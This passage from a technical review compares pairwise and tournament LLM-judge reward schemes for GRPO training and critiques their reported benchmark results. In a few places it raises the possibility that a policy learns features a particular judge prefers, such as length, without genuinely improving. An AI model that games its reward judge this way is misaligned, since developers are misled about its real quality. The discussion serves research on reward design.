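The timing of the criteria matters too. A judge that writes them before seeing the responses does about as well as one that scores each response alone. If it sees both responses first, accuracy on users' votes rises from 75.5 to 80.6, and listing the differences raises it to 82.3. Adapting the criteria to the pair appears to account for most of the benefit, which is a problem for anyone who wants a fixed rubric to decide the comparison. But the refined guideline may overstate the full system's accuracy, since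 Jia and colleagues chose it for how well it did in pairwise judging. Going back to the original wording lowers accuracy on users' votes by 7.7 points, more than any other change in the table. The additions for particular domains add 1.4 points there.

How the benchmarks treated ties may also matter. OpenRS accepts a winner only if the judge picks the same response in both orders, and otherwise records "same". With the large judge, it recorded "same" on 20.1% of the PPE pairs. If all of these ties had counted as errors, accuracy could not have exceeded 79.9%, but the paper reports 82.3%. If each tie earned half a point, that figure can fairly be compared with the accuracy of a reward model, which almost never ties. If ties were left out of the scoring, breaking each one at random would lower OpenRS's accuracy to about 76%, below the reward model's 79.6%.

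Jia and colleagues also used OpenRS to train a policy with 235 billion parameters, changing only the reward between runs. The average over five public benchmarks was 68.4 with a scalar reward model, 69.4 with OpenRS scoring each response alone, and 71.3 with full OpenRS. Most of the 2.9-point gain over the reward model comes from JudgeMark-v2, a test of how well a model grades creative writing, which rose from 43.8 to 54.4; the average gain on the other four benchmarks is about 1 point. IFScale, which tests instruction following, rose from 54.8 to 59.0, while EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, fell from 82.2 to 81.2 even though the guideline calls for empathy. Differences of a point may be chance, since there is only one policy model and a single figure per condition. Scoring took 45% of the time in each training step, with 128 processors reserved for the judge.

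During training, the judge declared more ties as responses became harder to separate. It called about 30% of pairs the same at the start and 45% by step 70, after which the share levelled off, so it still ordered more than half of the pairs. On the benchmarks, the same judge tied 6% to 20% of pairs. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to the training responses all coming from a single policy, which makes them more similar than the responses in benchmark pairs. They consider these ties useful because they filter out comparisons that the judge cannot make reliably. Training drops a prompt altogether if too many of its pairs are tied.

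### Whether separate verdicts carry more information

Xie and colleagues extend their objection to pairwise verdicts into a general argument for judging responses separately. They conclude that pointwise labels are richer because a preference can be derived from two responses' totals on the same rubric, but the rubric verdicts can't be recovered from a preference.

This is right as long as the verdicts differ. For Answers D and E, the derived preference is a tie. A physician who reads both will prefer D, but one cannot derive that preference from the fourteen verdicts because none of them concerns potassium. One can always derive a comparison of totals. The preference of a judge who has read both responses is separate evidence, and once every response passes, it may be the only evidence about which is better.

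The human check in the same paper doesn't test ties, because Xie and colleagues selected only pairs with different scores. On 96% of those 50 pairs, a human reader's verdicts gave the same order as GPT-4o's. Their benchmark contains many ties. For each of its 1,042 questions, GPT-4o wrote one response with the rubric in view, and they kept the question only if that response scored 10 out of 10. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, answered the same questions without seeing the rubric and also scored 10 on 486 of them (47%), so the derived preference on those questions is a tie. The two responses may well be equally good in some of these pairs, but the verdicts can't show whether they are.

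The argument also assumes that a comparison yields only a winner, which is true if developers keep only the judge's final choice. A judge that compares the responses on each criterion also records where they differ, but not whether either is good enough. A verdict of +1 on the explanation of the partial dose means that one explanation is slightly better, but both could be good or both bad. A developer who kept only the comparisons would therefore not notice if a later version of the policy began to fail the criteria again. The judge in *Support Vector Rubrics* returns both the pass or fail and the comparison, so developers don't have to choose between them.

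## From pairwise verdicts to rankings and rewards

GRPO needs a reward for every response in a group, but a comparison shows only which of two responses the judge prefers. Developers must therefore choose which pairs to compare and how to turn the verdicts into numbers. Suppose the policy generates eight answers to the bicarbonate question and each passes all seven criteria. The eight answers form 28 pairs. Some schemes compare all 28, while others compare only seven pairs.

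### Comparing every pair

In the most thorough scheme, each response meets each of the others once, and its reward is its win rate:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / (N − 1)

In a group of N = 8 responses, a judge that always picks the better response in each pair produces win rates of 1, 6/7, 5/7 and so on down to 0. Every response faces the same opponents, so no response gets a higher win rate by drawing weaker ones, and one wrong verdict changes a response's win rate by only 1/7. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the same verdicts wouldn't change the order, because the model ranks responses by their number of wins when every pair meets once.

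Win rates don't record how much better one answer is than another. With a consistent judge, eight answers that differ by a sentence get the same evenly spaced rewards as eight that range from excellent to dangerous. The number of comparisons also grows faster than the group, since N answers need N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 28 for eight answers and 120 for 16.

### Comparing with one anchor

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, pick one response from the group at random and compare the others with it, which takes seven comparisons for a group of eight. They train models for creative writing. Their judge writes principles suited to the pair, criticises both texts and gives each a score from 0 to 10. The reward has two levels:

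reward = +1 if the response outscores the reference in every vote, −1 otherwise

This number serves directly as the advantage, without GRPO's subtraction and division. If the reference is the third-best response, the best two get +1 and the other five get −1. If it is the best, all seven others get −1. A single group therefore gives a crude signal, but the effect of the reference choice averages out over many groups. With a consistent judge, a response's average reward over all possible references rises with its win rate, so the scheme gives a noisy estimate of the all-pairs result with fewer comparisons.

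Jia and colleagues argue that the advantages average zero and need no normalising, but that is true only if the judge always reaches a clear verdict. A response that equals the reference gets −1, and so does one that wins some votes and loses others. In a group of eight equally good answers, most could easily get −1, and training would then push the policy away from good answers. The method includes a further sampling step that may remove some of these groups. OpenRS also compares responses with a reference from the group, but it keeps the judge's graded margin instead of reducing it to two levels.

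ArenaRL tests a version in which the anchor is the response that the policy produces when it always takes the most probable next token. The judge compares each response with the anchor in both orders, scoring both responses each time, and these scores determine the ranking. The scores can distinguish more than two levels of quality, but two strong answers that both beat the anchor easily may still get similar scores because the judge never compares them directly.

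### Knockout tournaments

A knockout also takes seven comparisons for eight responses, with four in the first round, two in the second and one in the final. It finds a winner with few comparisons but ranks the other responses badly. Even with a perfect judge, a random draw pairs the best two responses in the first round one time in seven, and the second-best is then eliminated in the same round as the worst.

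Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by seeding. They first compare seven responses with the anchor to get a provisional order, then arrange the knockout so that the top two seeds can meet only in the final. The two stages take 2(N − 1) comparisons, or 14 for a group of eight. Responses eliminated in the same round are ordered by the scores they have collected so far. The final places become rewards:

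reward = 1 − place / (N − 1)

The winner has place 0 and the last response has place N − 1, so the rewards again run evenly from 1 to 0. After GRPO's normalisation, the advantages in a group of eight run from about +1.5 to −1.5, however similar the responses are. One wrong verdict can lower a response's reward much more than in the all-pairs scheme. If the best response is wrongly judged to have lost its first match, it can finish no higher than fifth, for a reward of at most 0.43.

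Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, don't use seeding and instead repeat the whole knockout with a new random draw each time. A response earns a point for every match it wins, so the winner of one knockout gets 3 points, the finalist 2, the losing semi-finalists 1 each and the other four nothing. The points accumulate over M knockouts, and the program rescales the totals:

reward = (points − lowest total) / (highest total − lowest total)

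Each response can earn one further point for using the required format. With a single knockout, a second-best response that meets the best one in the first round gets an advantage of about −0.8. Repeating the draw M times makes an unlucky draw matter less but takes 7M comparisons. At M = 4, that equals the 28 comparisons of the all-pairs scheme, although some pairs will have met several times and others never. Yang and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero to remove randomness, so repeating a match adds little unless the order of the two responses changes.

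They also try a version in which the judge sees four responses at once and picks two. Two calls reduce eight responses to four, and a third picks two finalists. This takes only three calls, but because the tournament stops there, a single tournament doesn't rank one finalist above the other.

### What the comparisons cost

| Scheme | Judge calls for 8 responses | For 16 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, one overall mark each | 8 | 16 |
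| One anchor | 7 | 15 |
| One knockout, random draw | 7 | 15 |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 30 |
| Three knockouts, random draws | 21 | 45 |
| All pairs | 28 | 120 |
| All pairs, separately on each of four criteria | 112 | 480 |

These counts assume one call per comparison. Judging each pair in both orders, to cancel a preference for whichever response comes first, doubles them.

The number of calls is an imperfect measure of compute because each comparison puts two responses in the prompt. *ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later system from much the same team as ArenaRL, reports the judge's calls and tokens for eight groups of 16 responses. Pointwise GRPO used 128 calls and 0.29 million tokens. Pref-GRPO, an all-pairs method first developed for image generation, used 960 calls and 3.87 million tokens, and ArenaRL used 240 calls and 1.52 million tokens. ArenaRL's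 240 calls amount to one per comparison, even though the method requires the judge to assess each pair in both orders.

Running times can differ even more, and call counts alone may not predict the difference. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, training to the end of the first epoch took 11 hours with pointwise rewards and 60 hours with a single knockout, even though the knockout uses one fewer call per group. It took 68 hours with three knockouts and 89 with all pairs. This may be partly because the responses are long research reports and each round of a knockout has to wait for the previous one.

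### Whether a cheaper tournament ranks as well

Zhang and colleagues claim that their seeded knockout estimates advantages almost as accurately as comparing all pairs. Their evidence is the performance of policies trained with each format, which also depends on everything else in training. Ranking the same groups both ways and counting the disagreements would test the claim directly.

The test has 250 travel-planning requests, 50 for each of five kinds of task. Two judges, Qwen3-Max and Claude-4-Sonnet, compare the policy's plan with a fixed plan from a strong commercial model. The score is the share of comparisons the policy wins, excluding ties. All the policies began with the same supervised training, which gave a win rate of 16.4%, and then trained with groups of eight.

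| Format | Comparisons per group | Win rate after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One anchor | 7 | 27.8 |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3 |
| Double elimination, random draw | about 14 | 30.2 |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5 |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9 |

A Swiss tournament pairs responses with equal records in each round and eliminates none. A double-elimination tournament removes a response after two losses.

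The seeded knockout does nearly as well as all pairs with half the comparisons. But its lead over the anchor comes entirely from one kind of task, searching for places near a location, where its win rate was 69.9% and the anchor's was 41.3%. On the other four kinds of task, the average win rate is 24.4% for the anchor, 23.2% for the seeded knockout and 24.5% for all pairs. The paper gives one result per format, and with 250 requests a win rate near 30% has a margin of error of roughly 6 points. The experiment shows that several formats that need fewer comparisons can train a policy, but it is too small to rank them.

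Group size seems to matter more than the format. With the seeded knockout, the win rate was 20.8% for groups of two, 32.5% for groups of eight and 41.8% for groups of 16. Larger groups are more likely to contain an unusually good response, and a tournament gives that response the highest reward.

GRPO with pointwise scores reached 16.4%, compared with ArenaRL's 41.8%, but only ArenaRL's judge saw the agent's steps as well as the final plan. *ArenaFlow* helps separate the effect of comparison from the effect of seeing the steps, because it includes comparison methods whose judge sees only the plan. Writing-Zero's rewards, which use one random reference, reached 25.8%, and Pref-GRPO's, which compare all pairs, reached 32.2%. Comparison therefore appears to help even without access to the steps, and comparing all pairs appears to help more than using one random reference.

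This evidence is useful, but the experiment isn't clean. The pointwise GRPO results match those in the ArenaRL paper on every task, so they probably come from the earlier runs. Qwen3-Max supplied both the training rewards and half of the test verdicts. Human and model verdicts agreed 73.9% of the time in ArenaRL's check, so the whole gain is unlikely to reflect one judge's preferences.

### Repeated knockouts and research reports

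Yang and colleagues test their method on reports that require web searches. They train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy, and GPT-4o writes a rubric of five to seven criteria for each prompt. They report scores on DeepResearch Bench after one and two passes through the training data. According to *ArenaFlow*, the benchmark's standard metric scores each report against a reference report.

After the second epoch, the best tournament scored 55.09, compared with 50.57 for all pairs. The abstract gives this 4.52-point difference as the gain over the strongest baseline, but GDPO scored slightly higher than all pairs, at 50.71. GDPO uses pointwise scores and normalises each criterion within the group before combining them. This suggests that better use of pointwise scores can sometimes match a full set of comparisons. GRPO with one overall mark per response fell from 38.60 after the first epoch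 to 32.14 after the second, close to the untrained model's score.

The table shows all ten tournament settings, with M as the number of repeats.

| M | Pairs: epoch 1 | Pairs: epoch 2 | Groups of four: epoch 1 | Groups of four: epoch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.40 | 50.20 | 48.79 | 53.14 |
| 2 | 51.01 | 52.96 | 49.99 | 53.64 |
| 3 | 52.28 | 47.81 | 42.60 | 46.04 |
| 4 | 46.33 | 55.04 | 49.90 | 50.32 |
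| 8 | 46.98 | 53.84 | 41.17 | 55.09 |

Scores don't rise steadily with the number of repeats, even though more repeats should make the ranking more reliable, with diminishing returns. Three knockouts between pairs gave the best result after the first epoch and the worst of the five after the second. Eight repeats with groups of four went from the lowest score in the table to the highest. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that different formats suit different stages of training, with sharp eliminations helping early on and larger groups helping once the responses are all fairly good. That may be partly true, but it doesn't explain why three repeats did so much worse than two or four.

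Each setting had a single training run, so chance is a simpler explanation. The ten scores after the second epoch average 51.8, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. That average is about 1 point above GDPO and all pairs, and four of the ten scores are below both baselines. If the settings differed only by chance, the best score would typically be nearly 5 points above the average, but the score of 55.09 is only 3.3 points above it. The fair estimate of the tournaments' advantage over these baselines is therefore closer to 1 point than to 4.5, and the data don't show which number of repeats is best.

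Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct supplied the rewards and also judged the results in the table. To check whether the policies' gains depended on that judge, Yang and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, rejudge policies from the end of the first epoch. Four tournament policies scored between 38.6 and 43.1, ahead of all pairs at 35.5 and GDPO at 33.5. This is the best evidence for the method, although the second judge comes from the same model family and didn't assess the policy that scored 55.09. GRPO with separate marks for each criterion, which had been the best pointwise method at that stage, fell from 42.79 to 24.22 under the second judge, below every other trained policy.

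They also tested on HealthBench-Professional, which is related to the rubric-graded HealthBench. The untrained model scored 47.3, the best pointwise method 50.6, and comparing all pairs 51.7, while four tournament settings scored between 51.1 and 52.5. Comparison again beat pointwise scoring, but by less than 2 points.

### Keeping a separate win rate for every criterion

One overall verdict per pair doesn't show which criterion decided it. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, have the judge compare every pair on each criterion separately, with ties allowed. The result is a table with a row for every response and a column for every criterion. Each cell is a win rate:

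M(i, k) = (wins + ½ × ties of response i on criterion k) / (N − 1)

Their published example has eight poems written for a user who says a girl doesn't give him butterflies, because butterflies leave and his feelings are here to stay. The table shows four of the poems.

| | Poem 8 | Poem 5 | Poem 1 | Poem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an original poem, not prose, advice or explanation | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
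| Expresses the contrast between butterflies and lasting feelings | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Uses imagery, rhythm or rhyme well | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Keeps a sincere romantic tone in the first person | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| **Reward** | **0.95** | **0.84** | **0.42** | **0.07** |

The program then takes three steps to turn each response's win rates into a reward:

1. It weights the criteria. A criterion gets more weight if the responses' win rates on it are widely spread and less if they closely track the win rates on other criteria. The program mixes these weights with the importance points in the rubric.
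2. It rescales the columns, multiplies them by the weights, and constructs two imaginary responses. One has the best value that any response achieved on each criterion, and the other has the worst.
3. It measures each response's distance to these two extremes and computes

reward = distance to worst / (distance to worst + distance to best)

For the first step, the weight from the table is proportional to

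spread of criterion k × sum over the other criteria of (1 − correlation with criterion k)

A criterion on which all responses tie has no spread, so it gets no weight from this formula.

In the first row of the example, all eight responses are poems, so a pass-or-fail judge would presumably pass them all on that criterion. Pairwise comparison is attractive because it still separates them, with win rates from 0.29 to 0.89. Some poems may be more original than others, but the judge may also have liked some better overall and favoured them on every criterion. The published figures imply an average correlation of about 0.76 between the criteria. Good poems may well be good in several respects, but a general impression would produce the same pattern, even though the judge is instructed to consider one criterion at a time.

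The method allows a complete tie, unlike schemes in which every match must have a winner. If the judge declares a tie in all 112 comparisons, every response gets 0.5 and every advantage is zero. But if it declares a winner in only one comparison, the winner gets a reward of 1, the loser gets 0 and the other six stay at 0.5. After GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the advantages of those two responses are about +1.9 and −1.9. A single mistaken verdict can therefore produce large advantages in a group of equally good responses. Plain win rates have the same weakness, since the division enlarges small gaps in any reward.

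### What MatrixReward's results show

Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,560 general requests with three to five criteria each. The table shows their main results and some variants. DAPO is a version of GRPO that, among other changes, discards groups whose rewards are all equal. SAW also starts from pointwise scores but adjusts the weights of the criteria according to how much the scores vary.

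| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatrixReward, one call per criterion | 85.35 | 41.23 | 61.83 | 63.66 | 63.02 |
| MatrixReward, all criteria in one call | 83.45 | 40.90 | 61.09 | 63.47 | 62.23 |
| Win rate from one overall verdict per pair | 83.60 | 39.98 | 60.59 | 63.00 | 61.79 |
| Weighted average of the win rates by criterion | 78.02 | 38.54 | 60.32 | 62.45 | 59.83 |
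| MatrixReward's table filled from pointwise scores | 72.33 | 36.91 | 60.40 | 61.81 | 57.86 |
| Tournament-GRPO | 76.56 | 33.66 | 59.63 | 61.43 | 57.82 |
| SAW | 70.41 | 35.16 | 61.59 | 62.53 | 57.42 |
| DAPO | 68.22 | 33.45 | 61.07 | 61.63 | 56.09 |

MatrixReward scores 6.9 points higher than DAPO, the best of the ordinary pointwise methods. Filling the table from pointwise scores, with the same weights and distances, gives 57.86, so most of the lead comes from comparing responses and not from the later arithmetic. A plain win rate from one overall verdict per pair reaches 61.79 with a quarter of the calls. That is higher than the weighted average of separate win rates for each criterion, so detailed verdicts don't automatically make a better reward. The full method used 2.00 billion judge tokens over the run, compared with 0.07 billion for DAPO. Putting all the criteria in one call reduced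 the full method's use to 0.52 billion tokens and lowered its score by 0.8 points.

The gains behind this average vary widely by benchmark. MatrixReward beats DAPO by 17.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.8 on Arena-Hard v2, but by only 0.8 on WildBench and 2.0 on WritingBench. With a second policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the gains are 32.4, 4.1, 1.1 and 2.0 points, in the same order.

In their usual form, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard have a judge compare each response with one from a fixed baseline model. WritingBench has the judge score each response alone, and WildBench has a version of each kind. The paper doesn't specify which version of WildBench it used or how it scored the other three benchmarks. If it scored those three in the usual way, the two largest gains are on benchmarks that resemble the training reward. The resemblance is even closer because Qwen3.6-35B-A3B both supplied the rewards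 and judged all four benchmarks.

This pattern has two plausible explanations. Pairwise comparison may be more sensitive, in which case a small but consistent improvement could win many more matches while hardly changing a score out of 100. Or the policy may have learned features that this judge prefers in side-by-side comparisons, without improving much otherwise. The benchmark scores can't distinguish between these explanations, but a judge from another model family or human readers could.

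ArenaRL's results on writing suggest that training with comparisons also helps on tests that aren't comparative. A judge scored the quality of the texts, and the policy trained with tournaments averaged about 77 across WritingBench's six domains, compared with 70 for GRPO with pointwise scores. This 7-point gain is much larger than the 2-point gain in the MatrixReward study, but it isn't clear why, because the policies, training data and judges all differ.

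The studies' results on tournaments also conflict. Yang and colleagues found that most tournament settings did better than all pairs, but in the MatrixReward study the plain all-pairs win rate beat Tournament-GRPO by 4 points. Three researchers worked on both papers, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the difference. The tasks differ, and the MatrixReward paper doesn't report how many times it repeated the tournament. In that paper, two methods that rank responses using all pairs scored 61.49 and 58.62. They differ mainly in whether the judge names a winner once or scores both responses in both orders. Such details, or chance, evidently affect results as much as the choice between a tournament and all pairs.

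### Why the reward cannot show progress

With pointwise rubric scores, a rising average reward is at least a rough sign that the policy is meeting more criteria, but relative rewards don't provide this sign. In a group of eight, the 28 comparisons always award 28 points in total, so the average win rate is ½. The average reward from ArenaRL's final places is also ½, and a single Tournament-GRPO knockout between pairs always awards seven points in total. These figures are the same whether all eight answers are excellent or all eight make the false claim about potassium.

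Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained a travel-planning model without any prior supervised training. They reported that on place searches, its win rate against fixed baseline plans rose from 0 at the start to 71% at step 160. Its average tournament reward stayed at ½ throughout, as the formula guarantees.

A rescaled reward may still change during training, as Tournament-GRPO's can when the points become more or less evenly spread, but these changes don't measure quality. Yang and colleagues therefore used the reward curve only to check that the computation was working and assessed the policy with an outside benchmark. Jia and colleagues plotted scores from a separate reward model during training.

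A relative reward also doesn't show when to stop training. Once the policy's responses are equally good, a scheme that requires a full ranking still produces advantages of the usual size. The judge's slight preference for longer answers could then drive all the updates, and the average reward would still be ½.

The policy's win rate against a fixed opponent can rise or fall, but it becomes less informative as it approaches 100%. If a stronger opponent is then substituted, later win rates can't be compared directly with earlier ones.

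## Using comparison only to break ties

Comparing every pair of responses takes many comparisons and gives up the rubric's pass mark. A more efficient design uses the rubric score as the reward wherever scores differ and compares responses only when they tie. The average score can still be used to track progress, and the judge's taste cannot overturn a difference in rubric scores. Zhu and colleagues trained ConRub-Med, a medical question-answering model, this way.

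### From three-state scores to tie-breaks

For each question, three commercial models independently propose criteria, and a fourth keeps only those that all three proposed. The rubric has at most ten of these criteria plus two general ones, on factual correctness and appropriateness, all weighted equally. The judge, Qwen3-32B, scores each criterion +1 if the response covers it correctly, 0 if the response says nothing useful about it and −1 if the response says something false, and the overall score is the average.

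Yes-or-no verdicts treat an omission and an error alike. On a rubric of three criteria, a response with two points right and one wrong scores 2/3, while a response with one point right and two missing scores 1/3. If each criterion is instead scored 1 for right, 0 for missing and −1 for wrong, the response with the error loses its lead, but the two responses tie at 1/3.

The policy, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, writes eight responses to each prompt. The final reward is the score minus a penalty for responses longer than 6,144 tokens. If any of the eight rewards differ, ordinary GRPO applies. If all eight are exactly equal, the tie-break works as follows:

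1. The program shuffles the responses into four pairs, so each response meets one other.
2. Qwen3-32B, under different instructions, compares each pair. It sees the question, the rubric and both responses, but not their scores or a reference answer. It may pick a winner or answer "same". A clear medical error outside the rubric may decide the matter, but a doubtful claim may not.
3. The judge repeats the comparison with the order reversed.
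4. If the same response wins both times, it gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1. Otherwise both get 0.

These numbers are used as the advantages, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If the judge reaches a consistent verdict on only one pair, the other six responses stay at zero. A response that wrongly loses its comparison gets −1, compared with −2.47 under GRPO for a response wrongly marked as the only failure in a group of otherwise perfect answers. With a consistent judge, a response's average advantage over all possible pairings is twice its all-pairs win rate minus one, so the four pairs give a noisy but unbiased estimate of the full ranking.

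The tie-break also added few calls. The whole run used 6,776 comparison calls, about 5% on top of the roughly 124,000 grading calls.

### A unit error that passed every criterion

In the published example, the task is to find the neutron dose rate one foot from a radioactive source. One criterion requires the answer 2.14 millirem per hour, and the first response gives it. The second response reaches the same number but labels it millirem per second, multiplies by 3,600 and concludes that the rate is 7,690 millirem per hour. The judge had marked both responses correct on all seven criteria. When it compared them, it chose the first response in both presentation orders.

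The rubric already covered this error. If the criterion judge had correctly returned "wrong", the second response would have scored 5/7 and the two would not have tied. The comparison therefore corrected the criterion judge's misreading. A second grading might have caught it too, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test that. Regrading could not separate Answers D and E, but the instructions allow the judge to prefer D for its correct warning if the draw pairs them.

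### How often the tie-break produced a signal

Ties became more common as training went on, and more of them were all-pass ties. An epoch is one pass through the training prompts.

| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 5,152 | 5,152 | 5,152 | 15,456 |
| Exact ties | 144 (2.80%) | 305 (5.92%) | 398 (7.73%) | 847 (5.48%) |
| Share of ties at full reward | 64.6% | 82.0% | 85.2% | 80.5% |
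| Tied groups that received a signal | 26 (18%) | 27 (9%) | 37 (9%) | 90 (11%) |

The choice of rubric also affects the tie rate. With yes-or-no scoring, 4.8% of groups tied under the consensus rubrics over roughly the first 340 updates, compared with 5.9% to 9.2% under rubrics written by a single model.

The 847 tied groups contained 3,388 pairs. The judge answered "same" for 2,923 of them, changed its verdict with the order for 314 and gave an invalid answer for 31. The remaining 120 pairs, or 3.5%, had accepted verdicts. Order-dependent verdicts outnumbered accepted ones by more than two to one, so checking both orders was essential. Chance agreement probably explains few of the 120. If the judge had picked winners at random in each order, at a rate consistent with so many "same" answers, the two verdicts would have agreed on a winner for only about eight pairs.

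The longer response won 60 of the 120 accepted verdicts. This even split is reassuring, because verdicts that agree across orders can still have length bias.

GPT-5.1, used as the pairwise judge in the same setup, provided a signal for 30.6% of tied groups, compared with 10.6% for the other judge. It may have detected more real differences, or it may have had a lower threshold for picking a winner. Zhu and colleagues did not check either judge's preferences against those of clinicians.

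Some evidence from outside training suggests that comparisons can break ties correctly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score responses to real users' prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, so many pairs tied. On 3,662 tied pairs in which one response had a higher reference score, GPT-5 named a winner 97.9% of the time when it compared the responses directly, and it was right 78.5% of the time. Accuracy ranged from 66.3% when the reference scores were close to 94.1% when they were far apart. The 66.3% figure is probably the better guide for training, where all eight responses come from one policy.

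The same study gives a reason not to compare everything. When GPT-4.1-mini was used to choose the best of four responses, pointwise scores captured 26.2% of the possible gain over random choice, while comparing all six pairs captured 12.3%. With GPT-5, the figures were 79.8% and 68.6%. These tests used only 100 and 40 prompts, and Landesberg did not test scoring first and comparing only to break ties.

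### Whether breaking ties improved the policy

The medical average in the table covers six benchmarks, including HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench. The general average covers the three benchmarks to its left. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

| Training | HealthBench-Hard | Medical average | WritingBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | General average |
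|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.30 | 45.98 | 82.55 | 41.98 | 87.25 | 70.59 |
| Consensus rubrics, yes-or-no verdicts | 32.71 | 49.26 | 90.69 | 58.08 | 45.29 | 64.69 |
| Consensus rubrics, three states | 36.40 | 51.51 | 88.65 | 55.86 | 44.36 | 62.96 |
| Three states and tie-breaks | 38.98 | 51.76 | 88.75 | 59.39 | 74.68 | 74.27 |
| Three states and a separate preference loss | 17.47 | 43.02 | 86.44 | 45.15 | 77.45 | 69.68 |

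Tie-breaking hardly changed the medical average, which rose from 51.51 to 51.76. HealthBench-Hard improved by 2.6 points, but two other medical benchmarks fell by 2.9 and 1.7.

The general average rose by 11.3 points, and IFEval accounts for about 10 of them. Even after that gain, the policy scored 12.6 points lower on IFEval than before training. Tie-breaking was therefore associated with losing less of an existing skill rather than gaining a new one. Policies trained on single-model rubrics, with yes-or-no verdicts and no comparisons, kept IFEval scores between 80.6 and 82.8. The severe drop appeared only in the two runs that used consensus rubrics without tie-breaks, and its cause is unclear.

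The IFEval advantage appeared at four saved checkpoints, growing from 15 to 30 points, so it wasn't limited to the last one. But all four comparisons involve the same two training runs, with only one training seed. Only 90 of 15,456 groups (0.6%) received any signal from comparisons.

The size of the updates is another reason for caution. The gradient, which determines the direction and size of an update before any limits apply, was larger in the run with tie-breaks in 432 of 483 updates. Only 77 updates contained an accepted verdict, so comparisons did not contribute directly to at least 355 of the larger gradients. An early tie-break can change what the policy writes later, but so can any small random difference. Repeating both runs with several seeds would help separate these explanations, as would a control run in which a coin toss picks the winner of each accepted pair.

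The full method also raised a 32-billion-parameter policy's general average from 72.67 to 76.14, with IFEval almost unchanged. No run at that size left out the tie-breaks, so it is unknown how much the comparisons contributed.

### The same kind of pairs in a separate loss

The last row of the table comes from a policy that kept ordinary GRPO advantages and used accepted pairs in an additional loss. This loss, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. For each pair it is

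loss = −log σ(2[Δ − Δ_old]) / 256

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the S-shaped function from the Bradley-Terry formula. Δ is the average log-probability per token of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and Δ_old is the same difference under the policy that wrote the responses. The number of responses in a batch is 256.

This policy did worse than ConRub-Med on all six medical benchmarks, and its medical and general averages both fell below those of the untrained model. It did slightly better on IFEval.

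The formulas suggest that the two methods should be almost equivalent, although the result looks like evidence against a separate loss. Training makes one update per batch, so Δ equals Δ_old when the program computes the update. The slope of the loss is then 2 × ½ / 256, or 1/256. Advantages of +1 and −1, averaged over eight responses and 32 groups, also carry a weight of 1/256. The same pair should therefore push the policy in the same direction and with equal strength under either method.

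If the formulas fully describe the code, the 8.7-point difference in the medical average comes from chance variation between two runs, and that variation would be far larger than the 0.25 points that tie-breaking added to the average. The difference could also come from an implementation detail that the formulas leave out.

### Dropping tied groups instead

Developers can also discard tied groups and train on others. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, does this for mathematics by sampling more prompts until every group in the batch contains both right and wrong answers. Tied groups left in the batch would still count in its average, making each update weaker and noisier. Adding this step raised the policy's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any of the five changes tested.

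On a rubric-graded task, replacing a tied group takes eight new responses and eight grading calls, while breaking the tie takes eight comparison calls and no new responses. In ConRub-Med, though, only 11% of tie-breaks gave any signal, while about 92% of groups in the third epoch had unequal rewards, so replacement provides far more signal for a similar number of judge calls. Tie-breaking makes sense if fixing the last errors on nearly mastered prompts matters more than practice on other prompts, which may be true in medicine.

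Replacement requires more prompts as ties become more common. At the 7.7% tie rate in ConRub-Med's third epoch, filling each batch would take 8% more prompts. At 44%, the highest rate in the co-evolution study discussed earlier, it would take 79% more.

Dropping prompts whose responses tie also changes what the policy trains on. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that it concentrates training on prompts of medium difficulty, because responses to very easy and very hard prompts usually tie. According to *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), dropping ties strengthens the push away from wrong answers on hard prompts more than the push towards right ones. In the experiments of *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), it hindered further improvement after accuracy peaked at around step 75.

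DAPO uses a program to check final answers in mathematics, so false failures should be rare. A rubric judge makes more mistakes, and dropping exact ties leaves those mistakes in the batch. Suppose the policy has mastered half the prompts and, as estimated earlier, 72% of the groups for those prompts contain a false failure. If the other prompts never tie, dropping ties raises the share of groups with a false failure from 36% of the batch to 42%.

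Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *InfiMed-ORBIT*, drop some of these groups: those whose highest and lowest rewards differ by no more than a set threshold. Before training, they also delete criteria that the policy already meets almost every time. Their best model scored 37.30 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 38.98 for ConRub-Med, which used less than a fifth as many prompts. The rubrics, data and scoring all differ, so these scores don't settle whether dropping groups or comparing responses works better.

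A third option is to reinforce the whole group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points to a method that scores each response against a constant instead of the group average. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) analyses adding artificial responses with a reward of zero. In a group of eight real responses, each gets an advantage of 0.33 when one artificial response is added and 0.97 when eight are added. According to the paper, a larger advantage doesn't produce better performance. Both methods reinforce Answer E's false claim about potassium as strongly as Answer D's correct warning.

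### Why near ties need a measured margin

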